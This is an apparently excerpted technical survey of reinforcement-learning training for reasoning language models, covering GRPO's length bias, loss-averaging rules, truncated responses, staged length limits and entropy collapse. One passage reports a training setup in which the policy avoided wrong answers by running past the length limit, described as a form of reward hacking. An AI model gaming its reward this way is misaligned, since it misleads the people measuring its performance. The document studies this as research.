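Two of the best-known replications, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, used PPO and also saw their responses grow. The PPO formula sums over tokens and doesn't divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that both replications' code divided the loss by response length. So did the three general training libraries they checked, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. If the code had followed the formula, the growth under PPO would have counted against a fault in GRPO.

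The mismatch between formula and code predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that it came from pretraining, where programs pack text into blocks of a fixed size. Averaging the loss over a block divides it by a constant, which is harmless and helps numerical stability. In reinforcement learning, responses differ in length, so the same averaging introduces the bias.

A team could therefore introduce the fault by using a standard library, even without choosing GRPO. For the same reason, the early PPO runs aren't unbiased evidence that responses grow when reasoning improves.

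### Three ways to average

*DAPO* reached a similar diagnosis from a different symptom. In its runs on a 32-billion-parameter model, averaging the loss within each response led to what the paper calls an unhealthy increase in entropy and length. Very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words, and the loss penalised those tokens too weakly to remove them. The paper also found that good reasoning in long correct responses earned little credit per token. Its fix was to sum the loss over all tokens in the group and divide by their total number.

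To compare the three rules, let the correct rollout in the group of four have 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones 500, 1,500 and 5,000. The table shows the push on each token, scaled so that a token in the correct rollout gets +100 under every rule.

| Response | GRPO: divide by its own length | DAPO: divide by the group's total tokens | Dr. GRPO: divide by a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | +100 | +100 | +100 |
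| Wrong, 500 tokens | −67 | −33 | −33 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens | −22 | −33 | −33 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −7 | −33 | −33 |
| Total push down compared with total push up | 1 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO give tokens the same relative weights within a group but not between groups. If another question had the same scores but responses ten times as long, DAPO would divide by 80,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and each token would count for a tenth as much. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant, so each token would count the same for both questions. DAPO also keeps the division by standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO removes.

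The token-level loss added only one point on AIME when the DAPO team introduced its changes one by one. The team kept it because it made training more stable and response length grow more healthily.

The last row of the table points to a problem with the newer rules. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, so when every token counts equally, the push away from wrong answers outweighs the push towards right ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that this imbalance is itself a bias. Whether it is depends on the definition of bias, because Dr. GRPO's gradient has the same imbalance and is still, on average, the correct gradient of expected reward. An update that is correct on average can still make training unstable, and the paper's experiments examine this possibility.

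Their own rule averages over the tokens of correct and wrong rollouts separately, then weights each average by the number of rollouts in its set. In the example, every wrong token would get −14 and the totals would balance. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems for 500 steps, changing only the averaging rule. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over six benchmarks.

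| Training set and model | Per response | Per token | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-17k, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5% | 33.6% | 34.2% |
| DAPO-17k, Qwen3-1.7B | 44.8% | 43.6% | 47.0% |
| Polaris, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.7% | 32.9% | 33.2% |
| Polaris, Qwen3-1.7B | 46.1% | 43.5% | 46.4% |

On Qwen3-1.7B, the original GRPO rule finished ahead of token averaging on both training sets. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, token averaging reached the higher peak on both sets but kept its lead to the end on only one. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to response length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses varied more in length, which makes per-response averaging more harmful, while Qwen3-1.7B had a larger length gap between wrong and right answers, which makes token averaging more harmful. This explanation fits the arithmetic, but the evidence comes from only two models, and many of the differences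 are only a point or two. Balanced averaging finished first in three of the four settings.

### When the bias lengthens responses and when it shortens them

Dividing the loss by response length favours short correct answers as well as long wrong ones, so it doesn't necessarily make responses longer overall. The net effect depends on which kind of answer has more influence on the updates.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that proposed Dr. GRPO) reports the clearest case of shrinking responses. It studies GSPO, a variant of GRPO that uses one probability ratio for the whole response instead of one per token. GSPO's gradient contains the same division by length. In training runs on a vision-language model that differed only in the loss, responses grew longer with GRPO and gradually shorter with GSPO.

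Their explanation is that GSPO clips whole responses at a time and, with a looser upper limit, clips more wrong responses than right ones. Correct responses then dominate the update, and dividing by length favors shorter ones. In ordinary GRPO the upward and downward pushes roughly balance, as in the first column of the earlier example, so Liu, Yin and colleagues consider the length bias there "not very significant".

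One correction to GSPO multiplies each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. With this change, Qwen2.5-7B's average response grew from 2,611 tokens to 3,940, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 11.8% to 14.7%. Qwen3-30B-A3B's average response grew from 6,757 tokens to 11,014, and its AIME 2025 score rose from 59.2% to 76.3%. Removing the division restrained response length in Dr. GRPO's experiments but increased it in these, where scores also improved. These results don't contradict the original derivation, but they show that the division doesn't always inflate responses.

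*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to find many objects in crowded images, uses the Dr. GRPO version of the loss for a similar reason. Early in training, shorter rollouts are more likely to have a positive advantage, so dividing by length makes the policy list fewer objects.

The effect of per-response averaging also depends on how much lengths vary within a group. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, found that it made training unstable on the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, where wrong answers ran much longer than right ones. It caused no trouble on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They traced the difference to how much lengths varied among responses to the same question. At the start of training, the standard deviation was 1.10 times the mean for the base model and 0.45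 times the mean for the imitator. If all the responses in a group had the same length, dividing by that length would introduce no bias within the group.

This helps to explain a null result from Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*. They trained the same R1 imitator on only its wrong rollouts, where nothing offsets the bias towards length, and then repeated the run with the bias removed. The model scored 35.0% on AIME 2024 with the bias and 33.2% without it. Capping responses at 8,192 tokens at test time lowered those scores by 5.3 and 4.9 points, respectively. If the bias had made the model ramble, the first drop should have been much larger than the second.

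Factors other than the loss also affect length. *CodeReasoner* (2025) trained a model to predict what programs do, and its responses became shorter under GRPO. The model had started with long, repetitive reasoning that often ran past the length limit and failed, so training favoured concise answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO reduced responses to almost nothing, apparently because a terse answer could earn the reward without any reasoning. Dividing the loss by response length may have contributed, but the experiment varied the reward and did not test this.

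*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that token-level averaging consistently gave longer responses than GRPO's rule, without necessarily giving better ones. This result fits the original account less well. Responses may be longer because token-level averaging also removes GRPO's preference for short correct answers, which matters most when the policy is often right. This is more plausible than the paper's suggestion that the policy extends its output to collect rewards at each step, because DAPO gives one reward per response, and spreading it evenly over the tokens creates no such incentive.

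### Whether longer responses show better reasoning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) make the strongest version of the artefact claim in *RL in Name Only?*. They argue that responses grow longer mainly because of how GRPO spreads credit over tokens, and that people have mistaken the added length for better reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. During training, correct answers became only slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter, then much longer.

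Samineni and colleagues then compared GRPO with a simpler method that samples responses, checks them and fine-tunes on the results. Wrong answers again grew longer when this method trained on both right and wrong responses, but lengths stayed about the same when it trained only on right ones. The growth therefore depended on learning from wrong answers, as the length bias predicts. The comparison doesn't show that dividing by length caused the growth, because they removed the wrong answers without changing the divisor. Pushing a policy away from failed attempts could also lengthen its responses by making it try more approaches before answering. Leaving out the wrong answers also reduced accuracy on Countdown, to 53.6% compared with 71.4% for GRPO.

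The bias comes from dividing each response's share of the credit by its length. Their paper also attributes it to sharing credit equally among tokens, but Dr. GRPO does that too.

R1-Zero itself provides some of the best evidence against the strong form of the artefact claim. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 MATH questions with those of its base model. Wrong answers grew from an average of 1,039 characters to 8,206, and correct answers from 621 to 4,965, both about eightfold. The length bias favours shorter correct answers, so it can't have directly caused their growth. Some of that growth may reflect harder questions that only the trained model could solve, since those need longer solutions. Some may have spread from wrong answers, because the same parameters produce both.

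*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) shows that such spreading happens. It tracked questions that the policy already solved in every rollout when training began. These questions contribute nothing to the update, so when responses to them kept getting longer, the change must have come from training on other questions. Responses to hard questions grew more and used more words typical of reasoning. This could mean the policy was learning to explore, but the length bias would predict the same pattern because hard questions also produce more wrong answers. A more telling result is that supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, which doesn't use GRPO's loss, also lengthened its responses to easy questions.

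The effect can be tiny on easy problems. In *R2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the length of answers to 100 grade-school problems early and late in a GRPO run. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. With accuracy near 80%, only about 20 of the answers were wrong, so the increase may be noise.

Part of the growth in response length is therefore an artefact of the training loss. On base models whose responses vary widely in length, the correction removes much of the growth in the length of wrong answers and the growth that continues after the reward levels off. It doesn't remove the early rise, when reward and length increase together, and the length bias can't explain why correct answers get longer.

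The remaining growth may not reflect better reasoning. DeepSeek had cited self-reflection, in which the model stops to reconsider its work, as a sign of new ability. Liu and colleagues found that the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, though R1-Zero did so more often. To test whether reflection helped, they took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected in at least one of eight attempts, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses with reflection to those without. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Reflection might still help during training by leading the policy to solutions it would otherwise miss, which the test did not measure.

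*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) measured how many distinct reasoning states a response passes through. Longer responses passed through more of them, with a correlation above 0.96, and accuracy also improved. But the share of states that were distinct fell as length increased, because the policy repeated itself more.

The most direct measurements come from Nohara and colleagues, who trained many versions of three models with length penalties of different strengths and compared accuracy with average length. In many cases accuracy rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. On the harder AIME 2025, the same model's accuracy kept rising with length across the tested range, from 13.3% to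 21.5%. Truncation doesn't seem to explain the declines, since doubling the length limit at test time left the pattern unchanged on the model they checked.

When each model tried a problem many times, its most common answer kept becoming more accurate as responses got longer, even where the average response had stopped improving or got worse. The longer-thinking models' most common answer was right on more problems, but their individual attempts differed from it more often. Longer responses would therefore look harmful to a team that scores single responses, but helpful to one that takes a majority vote over many.

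In the same study, Nohara and colleagues tried a published method for keeping responses short, which samples 16 responses and trains only on the 8 shortest. Responses instead grew longer than in a run with no length control. They suggest this is probably because discarding the longest responses also discards the long wrong ones, so the policy is never penalized for them and doesn't learn to avoid them. GRPO's division by length causes a milder form of the same problem, since it keeps long wrong responses in the update but gives each of their tokens very little weight.

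## Truncated responses and the length limit

The length limit also affects how long responses become during training, apart from how the loss divides credit among tokens. Every run needs a limit because long responses take a lot of compute to sample and some would never end. A truncated response has no final answer, so the verifier scores it as wrong. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* points out that this happens even when the reasoning so far is valid.

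Suppose four rollouts answer a question under a limit of 8,192 tokens. One finishes with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The limit cuts off the other two, one of them two lines short of the right answer. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, so the wrong answer and both truncated responses get the same advantage, −0.58, and the update makes every token of the nearly complete solution less likely. If the loss counts all tokens equally, the truncated responses also receive the largest total penalty, because they are the longest in the group.

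### Finishing and being right

For a question x, let p(x) be the probability that a rollout finishes within the limit, and a(x) the accuracy of the rollouts that finish. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for that question is

$$
\mathbb{E}[r\mid x]=p(x)\,a(x)+\big(1-p(x)\big)\cdot 0=p(x)\,a(x)
$$

because truncated rollouts always score 0. Averaging over the training questions gives the identity that He and colleagues derive in the Skywork report:

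$$
J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(x)\,a(x)\big]
$$

Training can therefore raise the reward by getting more responses to finish, by making the finished ones more accurate, or by improving one of these enough to outweigh a decline in the other. For example, if the share of responses that finish rises from 60% to 90% while the accuracy of finished responses falls from 60% to 50%, the average reward rises from 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) to 0.45 (0.9 × 0.5).

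That drop can occur even if the policy reasons as well as before. In the example, 36 of the first 60 finished responses were right. If those 60 would be equally accurate after training, the 30 newly finished responses include 9 right answers, an accuracy of 30%. Such low accuracy would be unsurprising, because long responses tend to come from hard questions. Alternatively, the policy may now cut its reasoning short and fail at problems it used to solve. Both explanations produce the same training curves, but testing the policy under a longer limit helps to distinguish them.

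At the example's starting values, one more percentage point of either factor adds the same 0.6 points of reward, but finishing is probably easier to learn than accuracy. A briefer style helps on every question, much as correct tags do, while higher accuracy takes different reasoning for each problem.

### The first 100 steps at Skywork

The Skywork run started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. Under a 32K-token limit, it averaged about 12,500 tokens per response on AIME 2024. He and colleagues set an 8K-token limit for the first stage of training, which truncated about 40% of responses in the first steps.

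The average reward rose throughout. In the first 100 steps, it rose mainly because the truncation rate was falling fast, while the accuracy of finished responses fell sharply. After step 100, that accuracy rose slightly. Judged by the reward alone, the first 100 steps would have looked like an improvement in reasoning. The early rise wasn't an exploit, because the reward was meant to count right answers within the limit and the policy was producing more of them.

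When He and colleagues tested the model from the end of this stage under a 32K limit, its accuracy on AIME 2024 was about the same as the starting model's, but its average response had shrunk from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. This fits the explanation that the early drop came from a changing mix of finished responses. It doesn't rule out a temporary loss of ability from rushing, because the policy could have recovered over the hundreds of steps that followed.

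### Three ways to treat truncated responses

He and colleagues wanted training to improve the finished responses instead of merely shortening the rest, so they tried masking, which sets the advantage of truncated responses to zero. They compared three strategies:

- **No mask.** Truncated responses count as wrong and receive a negative advantage.
- **Mask before.** Truncated responses get zero advantage, and the group's mean and standard deviation come from the finished responses alone.
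- **Mask after.** Truncated responses get zero advantage but still count as zeros in the group's mean and standard deviation.

The table applies each strategy to the earlier group of four, with totals calculated before rounding.

| Rollout | No mask | Mask before | Mask after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, right | +1.73 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| Finished, wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| Truncated, first | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
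| Truncated, second | −0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for finished rollouts | +1.15 | 0 | +1.15 |
| Total for truncated rollouts | −1.15 | 0 | 0 |

Without a mask, the update encourages finishing and discourages truncation. Masking truncated responses after calculating the advantages stops the update from discouraging truncation, but it still encourages finishing. Masking them before the calculation removes both effects, because the advantages of the finished responses then add up to zero. A wrong answer then loses a full point while a truncated response loses nothing, so a response that is probably heading for a wrong answer is penalized less if it runs past the limit.

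Masking truncated responses before the calculation trains the policy to raise a(x), the accuracy among finished responses, and ignore p(x), the share of responses that finish. If 60 of 100 rollouts finish and 36 are right, accuracy among finished responses is 60% and the overall reward is 0.36. If 15 of the wrong responses and 3 of the right ones then run past the limit, 42 finish and 33 are right. Accuracy among finished responses rises to 79%, while the overall reward falls to 0.33.

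The same pattern appeared in Skywork's experiment, which used the same kind of starting model, an 8K limit and 16 rollouts per question. Masking before the calculation made truncation rise and overall accuracy fall, a failure that He and colleagues called a form of reward hacking. Under the other two strategies, overall accuracy kept rising, but the accuracy of finished responses dropped sharply at the start. Of the three strategies, masking after the calculation gave the intermediate results, as the totals in the table would suggest.

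He and colleagues decided against any mask because masking brought no lasting benefit. When tested under a 32K limit, where few responses are truncated, all three models had the same accuracy on AIME 2024, and the one trained without a mask used far fewer tokens. Its accuracy rose further once the second stage allowed longer responses. They suggest that a shrinking effective batch may also have hurt masking before the calculation, since every truncated response it ignored left less data for the update. Many of the responses truncated at 8K were presumably sound, given how long the starting model's responses were, but penalising them seems to have done no permanent harm.

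### DAPO's filter and soft penalty

The *DAPO* team had reached the opposite conclusion. It reasoned that a penalty for excessive length alone could confuse the policy about whether its reasoning was valid. Its first remedy, overlong filtering, leaves truncated responses out of the loss. This made training much more stable and raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36. *DAPO* then added its other changes one at a time:

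| Training setup | AIME 2024 | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | – |
| + overlong filtering | 36 | 6 |
| + a looser upper clip | 38 | 2 |
| + soft length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |

The two measures aimed at overlong responses account for 9 of the 20 points gained, but each row of the table includes the changes above it, so the size of each gain depends on the order. The team added filtering to plain GRPO, but added dynamic sampling, which replaces questions whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, after four other improvements. The table doesn't show how much either would have added in the other's position. The smaller gains are also uncertain. The team averaged 32 attempts per problem, which reduces the noise from sampling answers, but repeating the whole training run might well change the scores by a few points.

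The soft length penalty replaces the sudden loss at the limit with a gradual one. It adds the following term to the reward for a response of L tokens:

$$
R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[2pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-L}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[6pt] -1 & L>20{,}480\end{cases}
$$

A response of 18,432 tokens is 2,048 tokens into the penalty zone, so it loses 2,048 / 4,096 = 0.5. *DAPO* scores a right answer as +1 and a wrong one as −1, so a response of that length totals 0.5 if it is right and −1.5 if it is wrong. Even a right answer that ends exactly at the limit gets 0, which is more than the −1 for a short wrong answer, so the penalty can never make a wrong answer worth more than a right one.

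The length penalty can still have a strong effect within a group. If four rollouts are all correct, but one has 18,432 tokens and the other three are below the penalty zone, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. After division by the small standard deviation, the long answer gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong answer would have received in its place. Dynamic sampling later removed such groups from DAPO's training, because it discards questions that every rollout gets right.

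The penalty also restores some of the pressure towards shorter responses that the filter removes. A response that finishes inside the zone stays in the loss and is penalized for its length, so the policy can learn to stop before the point where the filter would exclude the response.

### Why filtering helped one team and not the other

The different scores for wrong answers, −1 in DAPO and 0 at Skywork, don't explain the disagreement. When only two scores are possible, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages in both cases.

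The starting models and length limits are more promising explanations. DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter base model that had not yet learned to write at length, and allowed it 20,480 tokens. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that DAPO's training responses settled at around 5,000 tokens, so at most a quarter of them could have reached the limit, and the true share was probably much smaller. Skywork began with a model that already wrote long responses and set the limit below their usual length, so about 40% were truncated from the start. Ignoring 40% of responses removes much of the pressure to finish and leaves the policy with an easy way to avoid wrong answers, while ignoring a small share has little effect on that pressure.

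The truncation rate can't be the whole explanation, because DAPO's argument about sound reasoning should apply better to Skywork. An 8K limit cuts off many solutions that would have ended at 10,000 or 12,000 tokens, while at long limits a truncated response is more likely to be one that would never have finished. Nohara and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 and found similar truncation rates at 32K and 64K, so most responses that exceeded the first limit also exceeded the second. *InftyThink+* (2026) tested the same model at five limits from 8K to 64K. Even at the longest limits, the model did not finish some AIME problems, which the paper attributes to repetitive or unproductive deliberation. A base model early in training may behave differently from this trained model, but the results suggest that filtering helped most where the truncated responses it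 protected were least likely to be sound.

A more likely explanation is that the two policies needed to change response length in opposite directions. Skywork's starting model could drop more than half its tokens without losing accuracy, so a penalty on its longest responses was useful. DAPO's base model had to learn longer reasoning, and a penalty on its longest attempts would have worked against that. Skywork also already used a token-level loss and a mechanism to keep entropy up, whereas DAPO added its filter to plain GRPO, which was less stable. Neither team varied the limit or the starting model while testing its filter, so these explanations remain untested.

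Agentica and Together AI later used overlong filtering to train DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter coding model that also began as an imitator of R1 and already wrote long responses. They raised its length limit to 32K tokens at step 180. The model card, *DeepCoder 14B Preview*, reports 58% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench after the 32K stage and 60.6% when the same model had 64K tokens at test time. It credits the filtering for the model's ability to use more tokens than training had allowed. However, the card compares DeepCoder only with its starting model, which had no reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the filter's effect. DeepCoder's developers also had a different aim from Skywork's. They wanted to preserve long reasoning, and the filter suits that aim because it weakens the pressure to be brief.

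### Raising the limit in stages

Another approach is to start training with a short limit and raise it later. Luo, Tan and colleagues introduced this in DeepScaleR, their 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. *FASTCURL* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the starting model's long outputs often contained repetition that contributed little, so training began with a limit of 8K to encourage more concise reasoning. At first, over 40% of the training responses were truncated. After about 1,000 steps, responses began to lengthen again, and the developers raised the limit to 16K. About 500 steps later, improvement levelled off, and they raised it to 24K.

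| Steps | Length limit | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,040 | 8K | 22.9% to 33% |
| 1,040 to 1,520 | 16K | 33% to 38% |
| from 1,520 | 24K | 38% to 43% |

According to the model card *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, each step used 1,024 rollouts in the first stage and 2,048 in the second. The starting score of 22.9% is lower than the 28.8% that Luo and colleagues list elsewhere for the same untrained model, probably because the 8K limit cut off some of its answers. If so, around 6 of the 10 points gained in the first stage could have come from learning to finish answers within the limit.

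Luo and colleagues estimate that copying DeepSeek's setup on a model of this size, with a length limit of at least 32K tokens and about 8,000 steps, would take 70,000 A100 GPU hours. Their run took 3,800. The shorter length limits in the early stages explain only part of this eighteenfold reduction, because the run also stopped after about 1,750 steps.

Skywork provides a better test of staging by training the same 7-billion-parameter model twice, once with a 16K limit from the start and once with 8K until step 540 and 16K afterwards. In the staged run, accuracy and response length began rising as soon as the limit went up, so the early pressure towards short answers didn't stop the model from writing longer ones later. Its accuracy caught up with the other run's within about 500 steps, and both levelled off at around 60% on AIME 2024. Staging saved about 100 hours of training over 1,000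 steps.

Choosing questions that need shorter answers can also reduce truncation. Song and colleagues assumed that longer questions tend to need longer answers, so they began their own 8K stage with the shorter-than-average questions in DeepScaleR's training data. By about step 160, the truncation rate had fallen to around 10%, and they moved to a 16K limit and the full dataset. Their model averaged 57.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for DeepScaleR, after about half as many steps, adjusted for batch size. They also point out that staged training is harder to judge in a run with a KL penalty, because each new stage replaces the reference copy, which gives the policy more freedom to change at the same time as it gets more tokens.

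*SIRI* (2025) repeatedly lowers and raises the length limit during training, instead of only raising it. The lower limit forces the policy to compress its reasoning, and the higher limit then lets it explore from the shorter version. Its results show better accuracy for the tokens used than models that compress length by other means.

A long limit may still be worthwhile in a very large run. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model during training to estimate where each run would stop improving. Raising the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens per response slowed learning but raised the estimated ceiling on held-out questions from 61.0% to 64.5%, a gain larger than their two-point error margin.

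### When every rollout is too long

A very tight limit can truncate all of a question's rollouts. They then all score 0, and the policy gets no signal from that question to reason better or even to write less. The identity doesn't reveal this problem because it describes the average over infinitely many samples, while training uses only one small group at a time.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *DLER*, where they used truncation on purpose to shorten responses. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that had been trained to imitate R1 and trained it further with a limit of 4,000 tokens and no other length penalty. At the start, all 16 rollouts scored 0 on nearly half the questions, mostly because all 16 were too long. The questions that still provided a signal were the ones the policy could already solve briefly. Later, all 16 rollouts were right on up to 40% of the questions,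 mostly easy ones with short answers. The policy adapted to these, and in a run without further corrections its responses settled at around 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

Truncation also made the advantages noisier. For the untrained model, their variance rose from 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. Under plain GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 declined steadily as responses got shorter. When Liu, Dong and colleagues divided the advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and ended about three points above GRPO's at a similar response length.

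Adding a looser upper clip and dynamic sampling recovered the rest of the lost accuracy, with responses over 70% shorter than the starting model's. Dynamic sampling helped because it skipped questions with no finished rollouts until the policy could finish some of them. Response length first fell quickly, then grew again towards the limit as harder questions were included. When Liu, Dong and colleagues added more elaborate length penalties to the same recipe, the penalties no longer improved the trade-off between accuracy and length, and only moved the model to a different point on it. The loss of accuracy that others had blamed on truncation came largely from how the update handled the resulting scores.

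### Rising truncation in long runs

In the runs described so far, truncation was worst at the beginning and then fell. Khatri and colleagues studied how truncation can instead rise during training. Their project used over 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model with 768 rollouts per update. Before reinforcement learning, they had fine-tuned the model on solutions of no more than 12,000 tokens, which would have kept early truncation low.

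These runs typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of responses were truncated. Performance then got worse and didn't recover unless the researchers intervened. The baseline, which resembled GRPO, broke down after about 3,500 processor-hours, when truncation passed 10%. A run that followed DeepSeek's GRPO recipe lasted about 6,000 processor-hours.

Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, ScaleRL, kept truncation below 5% for over 90% of training on the same model. Truncation sometimes approached 7% with 2,048 questions per batch, but training stayed stable. With a generation limit of 34,000 tokens, truncation briefly reached about 4% and then fell below 2%. It stayed below 2% throughout training on a much larger model, Llama-4 Scout, which they attribute partly to that model's better control of length.

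Khatri and colleagues attribute the instability to a smaller effective batch, since truncated responses drop out of it. That alone doesn't seem to explain it. With 12% truncation, a batch of 768 still has about 676 usable rollouts, and a ScaleRL run with batches of only 512 reached nearly the same estimated ceiling, 60.5% compared with 61.0%. The loss of the longest rollouts, which probably belong to the hardest questions, may matter more. Truncation could also rise because the policy is already failing and has started producing long, unfocused responses. Khatri and colleagues found high truncation and instability together across many runs but didn't change the truncation rate on its own, so their results support truncation as a warning sign more firmly than as a cause.

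The truncation rate is also a poor guide without knowing whether it is rising or falling. Skywork's run and DeepScaleR both began with around 40% of responses truncated, far above the range that Khatri and colleagues found dangerous, and both improved as the rate fell.

Multi-turn tasks can reach the limit sooner because the whole exchange has to fit within it. *Earl* (2025) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learned noughts and crosses in games of about three turns, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per game. The average response length per turn grew steadily from early in training. By step 13, games were reaching the limit, and performance collapsed soon afterwards.

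### Forcing an answer before the limit

A team can make the model stop thinking and answer, instead of penalising a response for running out of room. Khatri and colleagues inserted a sentence telling the model that time was up and to give a final answer, followed by the tag that closes the thinking section. They interrupted at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, so that the model wouldn't adapt to one fixed length, and left about 2,000 tokens for the solution.

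Interrupting a response gives sound but slow reasoning a chance to earn a reward. Under a plain limit, a response that has nearly solved the problem scores the same as one that has made no progress. After an interruption, the nearly solved response has a fair chance of giving the right answer and the other probably doesn't, so the verifier can score them differently. Some responses still reach the limit because the model ignores the instruction or writes too long a solution. Khatri and colleagues think the interruptions worked better on the larger model because it followed instructions more reliably.

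The ScaleRL team then replaced the interruptions in its recipe with a soft length penalty modelled on DAPO's and trained for 16,000 processor-hours. The penalty applied only to correct answers, starting at 12,000 tokens and rising to a full point at 14,000. It brought no improvement, and the difference between the two runs' estimated ceilings was within the margin of error. The JustRL team found that adding a length penalty to its simpler recipe made performance worse.

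## Entropy collapse and the loss of exploration

A policy can also stop learning because it writes almost the same response to a given prompt every time, even when its responses finish well within the length limit. In this failure, called entropy collapse, the policy's next-token probabilities concentrate on a few tokens early in training and stay there. *DAPO* reports that in its first runs with plain PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical.

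### How a policy narrows

Suppose some questions allow two methods, and the policy initially uses a familiar one in 90% of rollouts and an unusual one in the other 10%. A group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of including the unusual method. On most questions the familiar method earns more reward, so updates make it more likely. Once its probability reaches 99%, only 15% of groups include the unusual method, and at 99.9% fewer than 2% do. Rewards can reinforce the unusual method only when the policy samples it, which happens less and less often, even on questions where it would be useful.

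The scores then become alike too. If the familiar method always fails on a hard question, every answer scores 0 in the 85% of groups that use only that method. The advantages in those groups are all zero, so the policy learns nothing from them, even though the unusual method might have solved the question. Questions that the familiar method reliably solves give no signal either, so training stalls while other problems remain unsolved.

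Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived when an update lowers entropy. They assume that each next-token choice has its own parameters, which is a simplification because a real network shares its parameters across all choices. For a small update with learning rate η, the entropy H of one choice changes by about

$$
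\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(a),\ \pi(a)A(a)\big)
$$

where a runs over the possible next tokens, π(a) is the probability of each token and A(a) is its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that were already likely also have the high advantages, and it rises when the update favours unlikely tokens. For a choice between two tokens at 90% and 10%, the entropy is 0.325, using natural logarithms. Moving two percentage points to the likely token lowers it to 0.279, while moving two points to the unlikely one raises it to 0.367.

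In a capable starting model, the likely tokens are usually the right ones, so training mostly lowers entropy. Cui and colleagues measured the covariance between tokens' log-probabilities and their advantages during a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B. It was largest at the start and stayed positive throughout. It was also higher on easy questions than on hard ones, so the questions the policy could already answer reduced its entropy the most.

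*Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found that words that steer an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", have higher entropy than other tokens. Self-checking and error correction also tend to appear where entropy is high. A policy may therefore lose these habits as its entropy falls, but the findings are correlations and don't establish that it does.

### Early onset and a formula for the ceiling

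Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and did nothing to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient updates. By update 800, both figures were above 93%. At Skywork, He and colleagues saw entropy collapse over a similar period in their temperature comparison. At a sampling temperature of 0.6, it took about 100 steps of two updates each.

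Cui and colleagues then fitted a formula that links accuracy R to entropy H:

$$
R=-a\,e^{H}+b
$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data, but they stayed the same across three training algorithms. Accuracy reaches its ceiling, b − a, when entropy reaches zero. If a were 20 points and b were 70, for example, the ceiling would be 50%. Accuracy would be 33.6% at an entropy of 0.6 and 47.9% at 0.1, so a run whose entropy had fallen to 0.1 could gain only about two more points, however long it continued.

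A curve relating accuracy to entropy, fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models, predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Cui and colleagues conclude that the policy gains performance by losing entropy.

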